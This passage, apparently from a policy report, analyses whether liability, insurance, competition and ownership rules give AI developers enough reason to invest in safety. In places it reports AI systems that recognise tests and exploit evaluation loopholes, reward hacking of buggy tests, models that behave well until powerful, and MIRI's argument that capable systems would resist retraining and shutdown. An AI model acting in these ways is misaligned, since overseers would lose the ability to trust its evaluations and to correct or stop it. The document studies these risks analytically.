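Trout thinks even rich developers have other reasons to take too little care. Much safety research helps a company's rivals as well as the company that pays for it, so each has a reason to leave it to the others. An accident at one developer could turn the public against all of them, and the careless company would bear only part of that loss. Managers who expect to stay only a few years have little reason to spend this quarter's profit on preventing a rare accident. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if a law required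 OpenAI and xAI to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident. If he is right, the formula gives an upper limit on safety spending, and companies may skip even some profitable safeguards.

### Harms that courts can reach

Liability works much better when the victims are identifiable and the company can afford to pay them. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI points to the protections it has built for younger users. Whatever the courts decide, the alleged victims are identifiable people who used a specific product, and there is often a record of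 what it told them. A developer that expects to pay for such injuries has a financial reason to prevent them.

AI companies may also have less legal protection than social media companies had. Section 230, a 1996 US law, largely shields websites from liability for what their users post. Moody's Analytics thinks it may be less useful to AI developers because they help create the content, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal story.

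Even social media companies can end up paying large sums. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to teenagers. It also agreed to limit how long teenagers can use the apps and to mute notifications during school hours. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026) gives Meta's 2025 revenue as $201 billion, so the payment is about one month's sales. Common Dreams' *$17 Billion Meta Settlement 'Will Make Social Media Less Dangerous'* puts the amount at up to $17.1 billion and notes that the deal still needed a federal court's approval when the states announced it. Florida's attorney general called the payments "peanuts" and refused to join the settlement.

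A month's revenue is a serious penalty, and the changes to the product may matter more than the money. But the process was slow. Newspapers reported in 2021 that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers, the first states in the case sued in 2023, and the settlement came three years later. The delay seriously harmed some teenagers. Meta could still change its apps afterward, but a developer that had lost control of an AI system would not be able to go back and fix it.

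Meta said the new protections would be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopted them too, according to CBS News' *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion*. The remark is self-serving, but lawsuits against one company at a time do have this limit, because a teenager who runs out of time on Instagram can open another app.

### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes a way to make liability work for disasters that no company could pay for. He observes that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which compensation would be impossible. Tort law, which lets injured people sue those who harmed them, would come too late in those cases, so Weil wants courts to collect some of the money earlier. When an AI system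 causes an accident that is small enough to compensate but reveals a danger of something far worse, the developer would pay punitive damages for the larger risk it took.

In an invented example, a system has a fault with a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a $100 trillion disaster, so the expected harm is $1 billion. The fault also has a 10% chance of causing a much smaller accident first. If courts add $10 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the developer's expected costs rise by $1 billion, which equals the expected harm from the disaster. A large developer could pay $10 billion, so it has a reason to spend up to $1 billion on removing the fault.

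The scheme would require changes to American law. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a forum post from February 2024, Weil explains that victims must currently prove negligence and courts can award punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. He would apply strict liability to AI developers and make punitive damages much more widely available. He is confident in his account of existing law but calls his remedies much more controversial.

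But a developer might prevent the small accidents and leave the large danger in place, for example by training a model to avoid the particular errors that lead to lawsuits. In reply to a comment on the same post, Weil agreed that liability could give companies strong incentives to eliminate warning shots without doing much about catastrophe. He proposes setting damages according to how closely the two risks are connected, so that a developer would pay most for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. That is sensible in principle, but a judge would need to know how an AI system's small failures relate to its large ones, and researchers don't agree about that.

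If the danger is great enough, even Weil's proposal would require damages larger than the company could pay, which is the problem it was meant to avoid. In the earlier example, the chance of a $100 trillion disaster was 1%, so the expected harm was $1 trillion. If a near miss had a 10% chance of happening first, the right punitive damages would be $10 trillion, nearly six times what the company is worth. Near-miss damages therefore suit cases where the chance of catastrophe is small and faults usually show up early, and would help least with the systems that pessimists fear most.

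Other lawyers give liability a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments write proper regulations. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. By early 2026, his proposal combined strict liability and punitive damages with a requirement to carry more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities increase, according to a notice for a talk at Harvard College (2026).

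### Insurers as inspectors

A company that could not pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against it. Shavell gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. If that person buys full insurance, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. So if governments want insurance to cover such harms, they usually have to make it compulsory.

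Compulsory insurance improves safety only if insurers can see how careful their customers are. In Shavell's 2005 model, someone with $100,000 might do $1 million of damage. Reducing the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point saves that person $100 a year on average. With $500,000 of insurance and a premium that falls as the risk falls, the same improvement saves $500. But if the insurer can't observe the improvement, the premium stays the same. The customer then has less reason to be careful than without insurance because somebody else will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard.

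AI insurers try to observe the risk by running simulated tasks and counting a system's errors, which the Wall Street Journal story describes as a de facto audit. These tests are becoming harder to trust. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. An insurer could still check a developer's computer security, its staff training and whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts. It would have more trouble checking how the model behaves outside tests, which matters most for catastrophe.

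In 2026 the largest developers could not buy as much insurance as they wanted. Munich Re, one of the world's biggest reinsurers, insures against errors by AI models, but only up to $50 million. Insurers who specialise in AI put the biggest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that these companies are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it doesn't exist.

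Many insurers are also withdrawing cover from businesses that merely use AI. In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American policies published optional clauses excluding injuries and damage caused by generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports that the insurer Berkley introduced a broader, "absolute" exclusion for any claim arising from anyone's use or development of AI. The brokerage Marsh objected in October that exclusions would increase uncertainty and disputes, and said it would advise clients to seek other insurers if theirs imposed them. Cyber insurers, by contrast, now often cover AI explicitly, though Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim.

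Insurers are nervous partly because so many businesses depend on the same few models. *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but could not price a fault in one widely used model that set off thousands of claims at once. Insurance works by pooling independent losses, and these would happen together. A developer that can't get insurance learns that experts consider its risks large or unknowable, which an optimist may see as commercial caution at work. But the refusals have not stopped any of the big developers from operating, because nobody requires them to have the cover.

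Trout wants the law to require insurance from only the few frontier developers, and only for named catastrophes such as the failure of critical infrastructure. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents, though the company did not fund his paper. Each developer would need cover of about $2 billion or more from an insurer with a strong financial rating. Developers couldn't use an insurance company they owned, as Microsoft and Google otherwise would. Trout argues that requiring thousands of businesses to buy small policies would achieve little, because insurers put in the most effort when a few customers have large policies.

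Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't offer that much. Trout therefore wants governments to encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and to threaten them with a more expensive pool run by the insurance industry if they refuse. Members of a mutual pay for each other's accidents, so they have a reason to inspect each other. The American nuclear industry developed such a system after the Three Mile Island accident. Trout would also combine the mutual with clear and strict liability, because insurers can save money by helping customers avoid blame when the rules are vague. Some cyber insurers, for example, have hired lawyers who kept damaging information hidden.

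Premiums alone would barely change a large developer's calculations. If the chance of a claim on a $2 billion policy fell from 1% to 0.5%, the fair yearly premium would fall from $20 million to $10 million, a negligible saving for a company with tens of billions in revenue. The policy would also add almost nothing to what a developer worth $1.75 trillion stands to lose, because without it the developer would have to pay the first $2 billion of any damages itself. Any benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections, its own safety research and its power to refuse cover. Those could be valuable, but the insurer would be acting much like a regulator, and how well it did so would depend on how the law set up its role.

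No insurer could cover a true catastrophe either. Trout puts the spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, or roughly 1% of the harm in the worked example. He accepts that the risk of extinction is commercially uninsurable and hopes that measures against large accidents will also reduce the risk of the largest ones. This is plausible for measures such as better security and monitoring, but less plausible when the danger comes from a model that behaves well only until it is powerful enough that it no longer needs to.

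### Executives would die too

A natural objection is that this arithmetic leaves out the people who run the companies. A bankrupt firm can't pay for a catastrophe, but its chief executive and their children might die in one. That would seem to give developers a reason to be careful that has nothing to do with money.

The risk to their own lives gives a company's owners and leaders a reason to pay for safety, but not one in proportion to the harm. Suppose that 1,000 owners, directors and senior staff of the company in the worked example would each pay as if their own life were worth $1 billion. Together they would value the safeguard at another $5 billion, half a percent of $1 trillion. With the company's own $8.75 billion, the total is $13.75 billion, far short of the $50 billion the safeguard costs. The billions of other people who would die have no say in the purchase. A catastrophe might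 also kill millions without killing the executives, who could reasonably expect to survive an epidemic better than most.

People don't really price their lives this way, and the objection is stronger than the arithmetic suggests when the danger is high. Hardly anyone would accept a one-in-four chance of dying this year for any amount of money. Fear of death may well stop developers from releasing a system they think will probably kill them. It gives much less protection against a one-in-a-thousand chance. Many people would accept that risk for a great fortune or a place in history, but it would be an appalling risk to impose on everyone else.

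The leaders of AI companies have also named much higher chances and kept building the technology. In statements collected by Trout, Dario Amodei put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25% in 2023, and Altman described the worst case that year as "lights out for all of us". These remarks show that someone can believe AI seriously endangers his own life and still go on building it, though they don't prove that either man was indifferent to dying.

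Overconfidence explains some of this. Trout points out that founders of technology companies tend to be unusually optimistic, and that the developer most willing to move fast is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. Even if ten developers all mean well and each judges independently whether a system is safe, the one that underestimates the risk most will decide whether it is released.

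The other explanation is that many of them expect a rival to build the system anyway. An executive who believes this compares the danger of building it with the danger of a rival building it. Suppose he thinks the chance of disaster is 10% if a careless rival builds it first and 8% if his own company does. Stopping would then raise his own risk of dying, so the more he fears for his life, the more reason he has to hurry. His rivals may be making the same calculation about him.

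## Does competition lower or raise safety?

Two companies racing to build AGI can both take a risk that neither wants, because neither trusts the other to slow down. Game theorists have studied this kind of situation for decades. But competition can also improve safety, if customers and staff prefer the more careful company and its rivals have to copy it. People call these effects a race to the bottom and a race to the top, and the AI industry has some of both.

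### Why neither company slows down alone

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) infer from these remarks that each company would prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals did too.

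Suppose two companies compete for a $100 billion market. They split it evenly if they work at the same speed, but if one races while the other is careful, the racer takes $90 billion. A disaster would wipe out both companies. The chance of a disaster is 2% if both are careful, 10% if one races and 20% if both race. The table gives each company's share of the market multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, in billions of dollars.

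| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 49, B gets 49 | A gets 9, B gets 81 |
| A races | A gets 81, B gets 9 | A gets 40, B gets 40 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B is careful, racing gets A $81 billion instead of $49 billion, and if B races, it gets A $40 billion instead of $9 billion. B faces the same payoffs, so both race. Each then gets $9 billion less than if both had been careful, and the chance of disaster is ten times as high.

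The amounts leave out all harm to the public, so even two companies that cared only about profit would want a rule that bound them both. This problem adds to the one caused by the limit on what a company can lose, which would make even a company with no rivals too careless.

A company's best choice depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose the chance of disaster is 50% if one company races and 75% if both do. Racing against a careful rival now brings in $45 billion, which is less than the $49 billion from being careful. But if its rival races, a company still does better by racing too, with $12.5 billion instead of $5 billion. Each company will therefore race unless it trusts the other to be careful. If the chances of disaster rise to 60% and 95%, being careful is better whatever the rival does.

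Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same pattern in a more detailed game. Two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm moves beyond what safety research can handle. When the danger is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, the firms may settle into either racing or restraint, and when the danger is high, only restraint is stable. Faster progress in safety research and more patient firms both favour restraint.

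This is some reason for optimism, because self-interest can stop a race without government help. But the firms in the game know how great the danger is, whereas real companies disagree about it. A company that thinks the danger is low compared with the profits at stake will race, even if the danger to the public is high.

### What rivals know about each other

Restraint is easier when each company can see what the other is doing. *Racing to Ruin* models two rival firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm learns instantly when the other stops, neither will go beyond a certain level of technology, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If the news arrives slowly enough, the firms may race until disaster strikes.

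Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that each suspect their rival will never stop. When trust is low, both always race to disaster. Better monitoring usually helps, but at middling levels of trust it can lead each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. Secrecy about unreleased models causes a similar problem in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, because a firm can build a long lead before its rival can respond.

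In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

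A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The mathematics is simplest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and all choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it has made a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at

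s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if µ/(en) is more than 1. Adding teams or enmity lowers the winner's safety. A larger µ raises it, because skill then decides more of the race and skimping on precautions gains less.

The table applies the paper's formulas with µ = 2 and gives the chance of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
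|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information generally increases the danger because teams use it to decide when to cut precautions. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it cuts them. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it cuts its precautions when a rival is close behind. However, making all capabilities public can be safer than having each team know only its own when skill matters little and enmity is low. And when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that cut its precautions.

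The two results about information can be reconciled because the models make different assumptions. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* learn how strong their rivals are and then choose a safety level once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has slowed down and can respond. Publishing test scores that show two companies nearly tied might therefore speed up a race, while letting inspectors confirm that both have slowed down might ease it.

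### How much difference a race could make

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate how competition affects safety. Gan models three companies moving from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, they get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their own joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe.

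Gan separates two reasons for the gap in risk. Each company counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds, and each hopes to win the market by arriving first. Each reason's share of the gap depends on which one is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest for the market explains 65% of the gap if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% if that chance is 25%. Adding companies strengthens each one's incentive to race. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

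These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would devote half their computing power to making models more capable. The figures are more useful for comparing remedies. If every company raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53.6%, far less than under the common rule. Gan expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

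Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries immediately, since none of them could get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a game in pairs. In each round, a player could advance one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they increased the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

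The results did not support the researchers' predictions that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher and that their general attitude to risk would matter. Players facing a 90% maximum took unsafe steps about as often as those facing 60%. In a later, exploratory analysis, players were much more likely to choose an unsafe step if their opponent had just done so. The evidence that falling behind made players reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests, since the effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI company risks other people's lives. The experiment modestly supports the idea that people in a race respond more to their rivals than to the danger.

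### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that a careful company can make its competitors more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because they liked one of its responsible practices. He asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. Competitors can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

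This is commercial caution, and it doesn't require the rival's chief executive to care about catastrophe. The account is plausible because companies compete hard for a few hundred researchers who can choose between employers. But it comes from the head of the company that benefits most if people believe it, and he gives no figures for how often rivals changed their practices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* confirms that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted similar safety measures, but finds limited evidence that the measures work over the long term.

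Amodei concedes that the race to the bottom is "very real". He also admits that a company has more influence over its rivals if it is ahead, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A lab that builds the best model to set an example gives its rivals a reason to build a better one. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

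Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running both races and so encourages others to do the same. That is a bad bargain if, as he believes, Anthropic's standard, the "top" that others are supposed to reach, is "still woefully inadequate". He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei accepts this but thinks it is less effective. Mowshowitz also worries that job candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, and so give other companies a false idea of what recruits care about.

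Mowshowitz is right that competition on safety doesn't ensure that even the most careful company is careful enough, though he doesn't prove that it won't be. Recruits and customers compare companies with each other, so a company can win them over by being slightly more careful than a rival, even if both fall far short of what the danger requires.

The race to the top will also probably spread safeguards that are quick and visible to outsiders, and erode those that take months or that outsiders can't see. A developer can publish a report on its model's risks without losing much time, and outsiders can see whether its competitors do the same. If it delays a release by six months, it may impress a few recruits, but a competitor that doesn't wait can take the market in the meantime.

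### Competition among AI companies' customers

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy (2026), a researcher at the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, uses a formal model to argue that market competition can increase spending on safety. Tsoy considers a single AI provider that sells its model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. The agencies bear the fines or the damage to their reputation, and both they and the provider can pay for extra training that makes such accidents rarer.

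The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit. An agency that reduces its accident costs can take business from the others, which benefits that agency but not the industry as a whole. With five agencies selling moderately similar services (0.5 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), Tsoy's formulas imply that each agency values a reduction in accident costs at 2.3 times its value to the industry. More competition doesn't always increase safety, though, because additional agencies reduce each one's profits and therefore the amount each is willing to spend on safety.

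The provider, by contrast, may spend too little on safety. Its safety training benefits every agency, but the provider earns money only through the fees it negotiates with them. If it captures half of the benefit, it has only half the incentive to invest. The agencies would together pay more for a safer model, but they bargain separately, so the extra payment never happens. A legal minimum standard would raise spending on safety, but too strict a standard could drive the provider out of the market.

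Optimists can cite Tsoy's result as a genuine example of competition raising safety, but it doesn't cover competition between frontier developers or catastrophic harm. Frontier developers correspond to the provider in Tsoy's model, whose incentive for safety is weaker, and the model has only one provider, so there is no race between developers. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that AI is not powerful enough to let one business drive out the rest. Tsoy's model also assumes that safety training costs money but never makes the product less useful. The provider isn't liable for accidents in the main version, and the measure of market welfare doesn't count the harm that accidents do to consumers.

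### Can ownership rules keep investors out?

Competition reaches a company partly through its investors, who can sell their shares or replace the directors if it falls behind. A company that wants to put safety first might therefore try to keep investors from controlling it. Anthropic's 26 October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public describes an arrangement that gives its founders 50.1% of voting rights, which the company says has no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

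The public can buy ordinary shares in Anthropic, which have one vote each and together carry 49.9% of the vote on general matters. A single special share carries the other 50.1%. It belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders, who each have one vote on how to use it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that another special share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. The trust is meant to have five independent trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. It can't dismiss the chief executive directly.

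Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public's interests alongside the shareholders'. In the filing, the company warns investors that this could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* The founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces but does not remove their financial interest in moving fast.

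These rules strongly protect against a shareholder revolt, since investors who want faster releases can't outvote the founders or choose most of the board. But they protect the founders' judgement whether or not it is careful. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* recalls that Meta for years resisted activist shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. Those investors wanted more caution than Meta's managers did. Anthropic's trust could restrain careless founders through the directors it appoints, but nobody has yet seen it do so in a serious conflict.

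Giving such guardians power over investors has gone badly before. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, found only one example before OpenAI and Anthropic, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the brand in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided to end sales by the brand's Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, then overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights.

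OpenAI's guardians, the directors of its nonprofit board, failed faster. They dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the board took Altman back, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Harvard law professor Jesse Fried said the attempt seemed to have harmed safety overall. Two failures are too few to prove that such arrangements can't work, but OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and still lost, because the staff could go elsewhere.

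Fried thought Anthropic's structure more workable because a supermajority of investors could at the time abolish the trust, so the trustees would back off before going too far. For somebody worried about catastrophe, that is a weakness, since the trustees would be most likely to back off when safety was most expensive. The founders' 50.1% now gives investors much less influence through votes. But whoever elects the board, Anthropic needs enormous sales to pay its cloud computing liabilities, which NDTV Profit puts at $750 billion.

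A developer without investors may still race to keep a rival from winning. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* have no shareholders, but they cut precautions because they would rather win than see a rival win. A founder who fears what a careless company or a hostile government would do with AGI has the same motive. Amodei wants laws that would slow every American developer, but he rejects a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

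## Why might AGI need more care than other products?

Whether a company will pay for enough safety depends on how much its product needs. If AGI resembles the jet engine, which engineers made safe by studying crashes, commercial caution might be nearly enough. Supporters of strict precautions think AGI is different because nobody could undo a bad enough failure, the system would have to behave well in conditions that nobody could test beforehand, and it might be capable enough to find the gaps in its own safeguards.

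Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has argued for many years that AGI needs more care than other products. He worries mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in every field. MIRI expects superintelligence to follow soon after AI reaches human-level generality. Someone who expects AI to stay near the human level for decades has less reason to accept his argument.

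### One attempt, untested conditions and a clever opponent

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky uses the loss of NASA's Viking 1 lander to show that a plan for fixing mistakes can itself fail. Engineers had designed the lander to accept new software by radio. In 1982, after six years on Mars, its battery was wearing out, so they sent an update to protect it. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact.

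AI developers plan to retrain or switch off a system that misbehaves, but this works only if the system can't interfere. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that a system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and keeps the same goal. A capable enough system would therefore have a reason to resist retraining and shutdown, even if nobody had given it an instinct for self-preservation.

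NASA lost the $813 million Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Propellant vapours had probably leaked past a valve, collected in the fuel lines during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers understood the physics well and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but they couldn't reproduce 11 months of weightlessness on Earth. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers face a worse version of this problem, because they understand their systems far less well and can't safely test how one behaves when it really could take over. Tests of a system with less power are a poor guide to what it would do then.

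Attackers on the internet search for weaknesses in software, whereas nothing in a spacecraft searches for the weak valve. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of data at a time, which allows about 10^2400 different inputs, and 10^100 of them make it misbehave. Then only one input in 10^2300 is dangerous. A billion random inputs a second would almost certainly not include a dangerous one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program may find one in an afternoon.

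Training searches for behavior that earns reward, and this search can cause problems without any malice. For example, if developers reward a model for passing a test, training can lead it to exploit a bug in the test.

Yudkowsky's favourite example of all three difficulties together is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building along its borders in 1929. French commanders left gaps where they thought an attack was impractical. They expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, giving them time to respond. In 1940 Germany attacked through the Ardennes, and France fell without a chance to build a better line.

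Some readers of *Irretrievability* pointed out that Germany also had only one attempt, and it won. We can therefore infer little about the chance of success from the fact that there is only one attempt. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, makes a similar point in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024). If a new bottle of water held a deadly poison, a person who sipped from it couldn't learn from the mistake, but this hardly matters because the water is almost certainly fine. The analogies with spacecraft and war explain why mistakes with AI could be hard to foresee and impossible to correct, but not how likely an AI system is to have dangerous aims.

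### Hiding a password file

In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017), an invented dialogue, Yudkowsky argues that even careful engineers usually prepare for a clever opponent in the wrong way. They rely on ordinary paranoia, which means imagining how somebody might attack a system and blocking each attack. Security mindset, a term he takes from the security expert Bruce Schneier, means looking for the assumptions on which the system's safety depends and removing as many as possible.

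Suppose a computer keeps a file of everyone's passwords. An engineer with ordinary paranoia hides the file in a protected part of the disk and then encrypts it. But the computer needs the key to check passwords, so a thief can steal the key too. The engineer could encrypt the key, hide the key to that key, and so on, until there were seven hiding places. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing, a thief would have a one-in-10-million chance of getting through all seven. But a bug that lets the thief read the whole disk would expose them all at once, and the code for each extra hiding place might contain such a bug.

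An engineer with security mindset has the computer store a "one-way hash" of each password instead of the password itself. The hash is a scrambled version that is easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse. When somebody logs in, the computer scrambles what they typed and compares the results. A thief who reads the file still doesn't have a password to type in. The engineer should still protect the file in case the scrambling method turns out to be weak, but the system no longer depends on the file staying secret.

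Yudkowsky applies the same idea to an AI system that improves while its developers sleep. They might guess, perhaps correctly, that it can't improve much in one night. He would rather have the system suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for somebody to check it, so that safety doesn't depend on the guess. He would also let it use only methods that a person had approved, rather than rely on an operator to notice a dangerous one and stop the system in time.

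A sensible company could adopt both rules, though they would slow it down. But both assume that the system can't fool the measurement or the person checking. Nobody has found a design for alignment that works like a hash, one that stays safe and useful however bad the system's aims are. The monitoring and restricted access that "AI as Normal Technology" recommends are a step toward such a design. But several monitors may share the weakness of the seven keys, where one flaw can defeat them all.

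Ordinary methods are often good enough. The expert in a sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, accepts that fixing bugs as they appear is sensible for software that can't destroy anything important. But a company needs some security mindset to know whether its software could do such damage.

The sequel also describes a start-up that builds drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. Its founder plans to think about security after the prototype works, and worries that a rival will launch first and misuse the market. The expert says people worry about rivals far more often than they worry that their own machine will go wrong. An AI executive's warnings about careless competitors are therefore weak evidence that the executive's own company is careful.

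Money may not solve this problem, because a company willing to pay for safety could still hire the wrong people. The expert suspects that people who lack security mindset can't recognise it in others, so they hire someone who merely talks well about risk. The earlier calculations of safety spending leave out this possibility. In ordinary computer security, break-ins eventually show who was competent, but AGI developers might not find out in time.

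### The six dimensions

In November 2017, Yudkowsky wrote a document for a researcher who had asked what a good AGI project would need, and MIRI published it in 2022. It gives the standards behind the six requirements mentioned at the start of this report, at levels from "token" upwards. The table shows the token and adequate levels for each requirement, and whether it mainly concerns a project's motives or its competence.

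| Dimension | Token | Adequate | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | The people in control don't oppose the very idea of aligning AGI | Every leader and board member understands the danger, and the board accepts that staff may be ready to erase the AI if it tries to publish it | Both |
| Research closure | Staff can keep a dangerous discovery secret at some personal cost | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and people learn only what they need to know | Both |
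| Operational security | Strangers can't wander through the building | Major governments can't quietly steal the code without unusual effort; guards protect a server room with no outside connection | Competence |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders don't openly praise dictatorship with themselves in charge | Leaders put avoiding disaster first and commit themselves to preserving people's values and rights in the long run | Motive |
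| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely understand that AI won't automatically obey them, and have hired technical staff who at least claim to work on it | Somebody with full security mindset leads the technical work with almost unlimited authority, and everyone expects alignment to be extremely hard | Competence |
| Resources | Enough money, computing power and good researchers to attract more | A two-year lead over everyone else | Competence |

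Commercial caution helps with some of the precautions AGI may need. A company wants to protect its code from thieves and its discoveries from rivals, and it needs money and computing power to compete. But it has less reason to pay for security that could stop a foreign intelligence agency. When investors fund several rivals generously, any one of them is unlikely to gain a two-year lead. Customers also have little apparent reason to pay for a board that is willing to let the product be erased.

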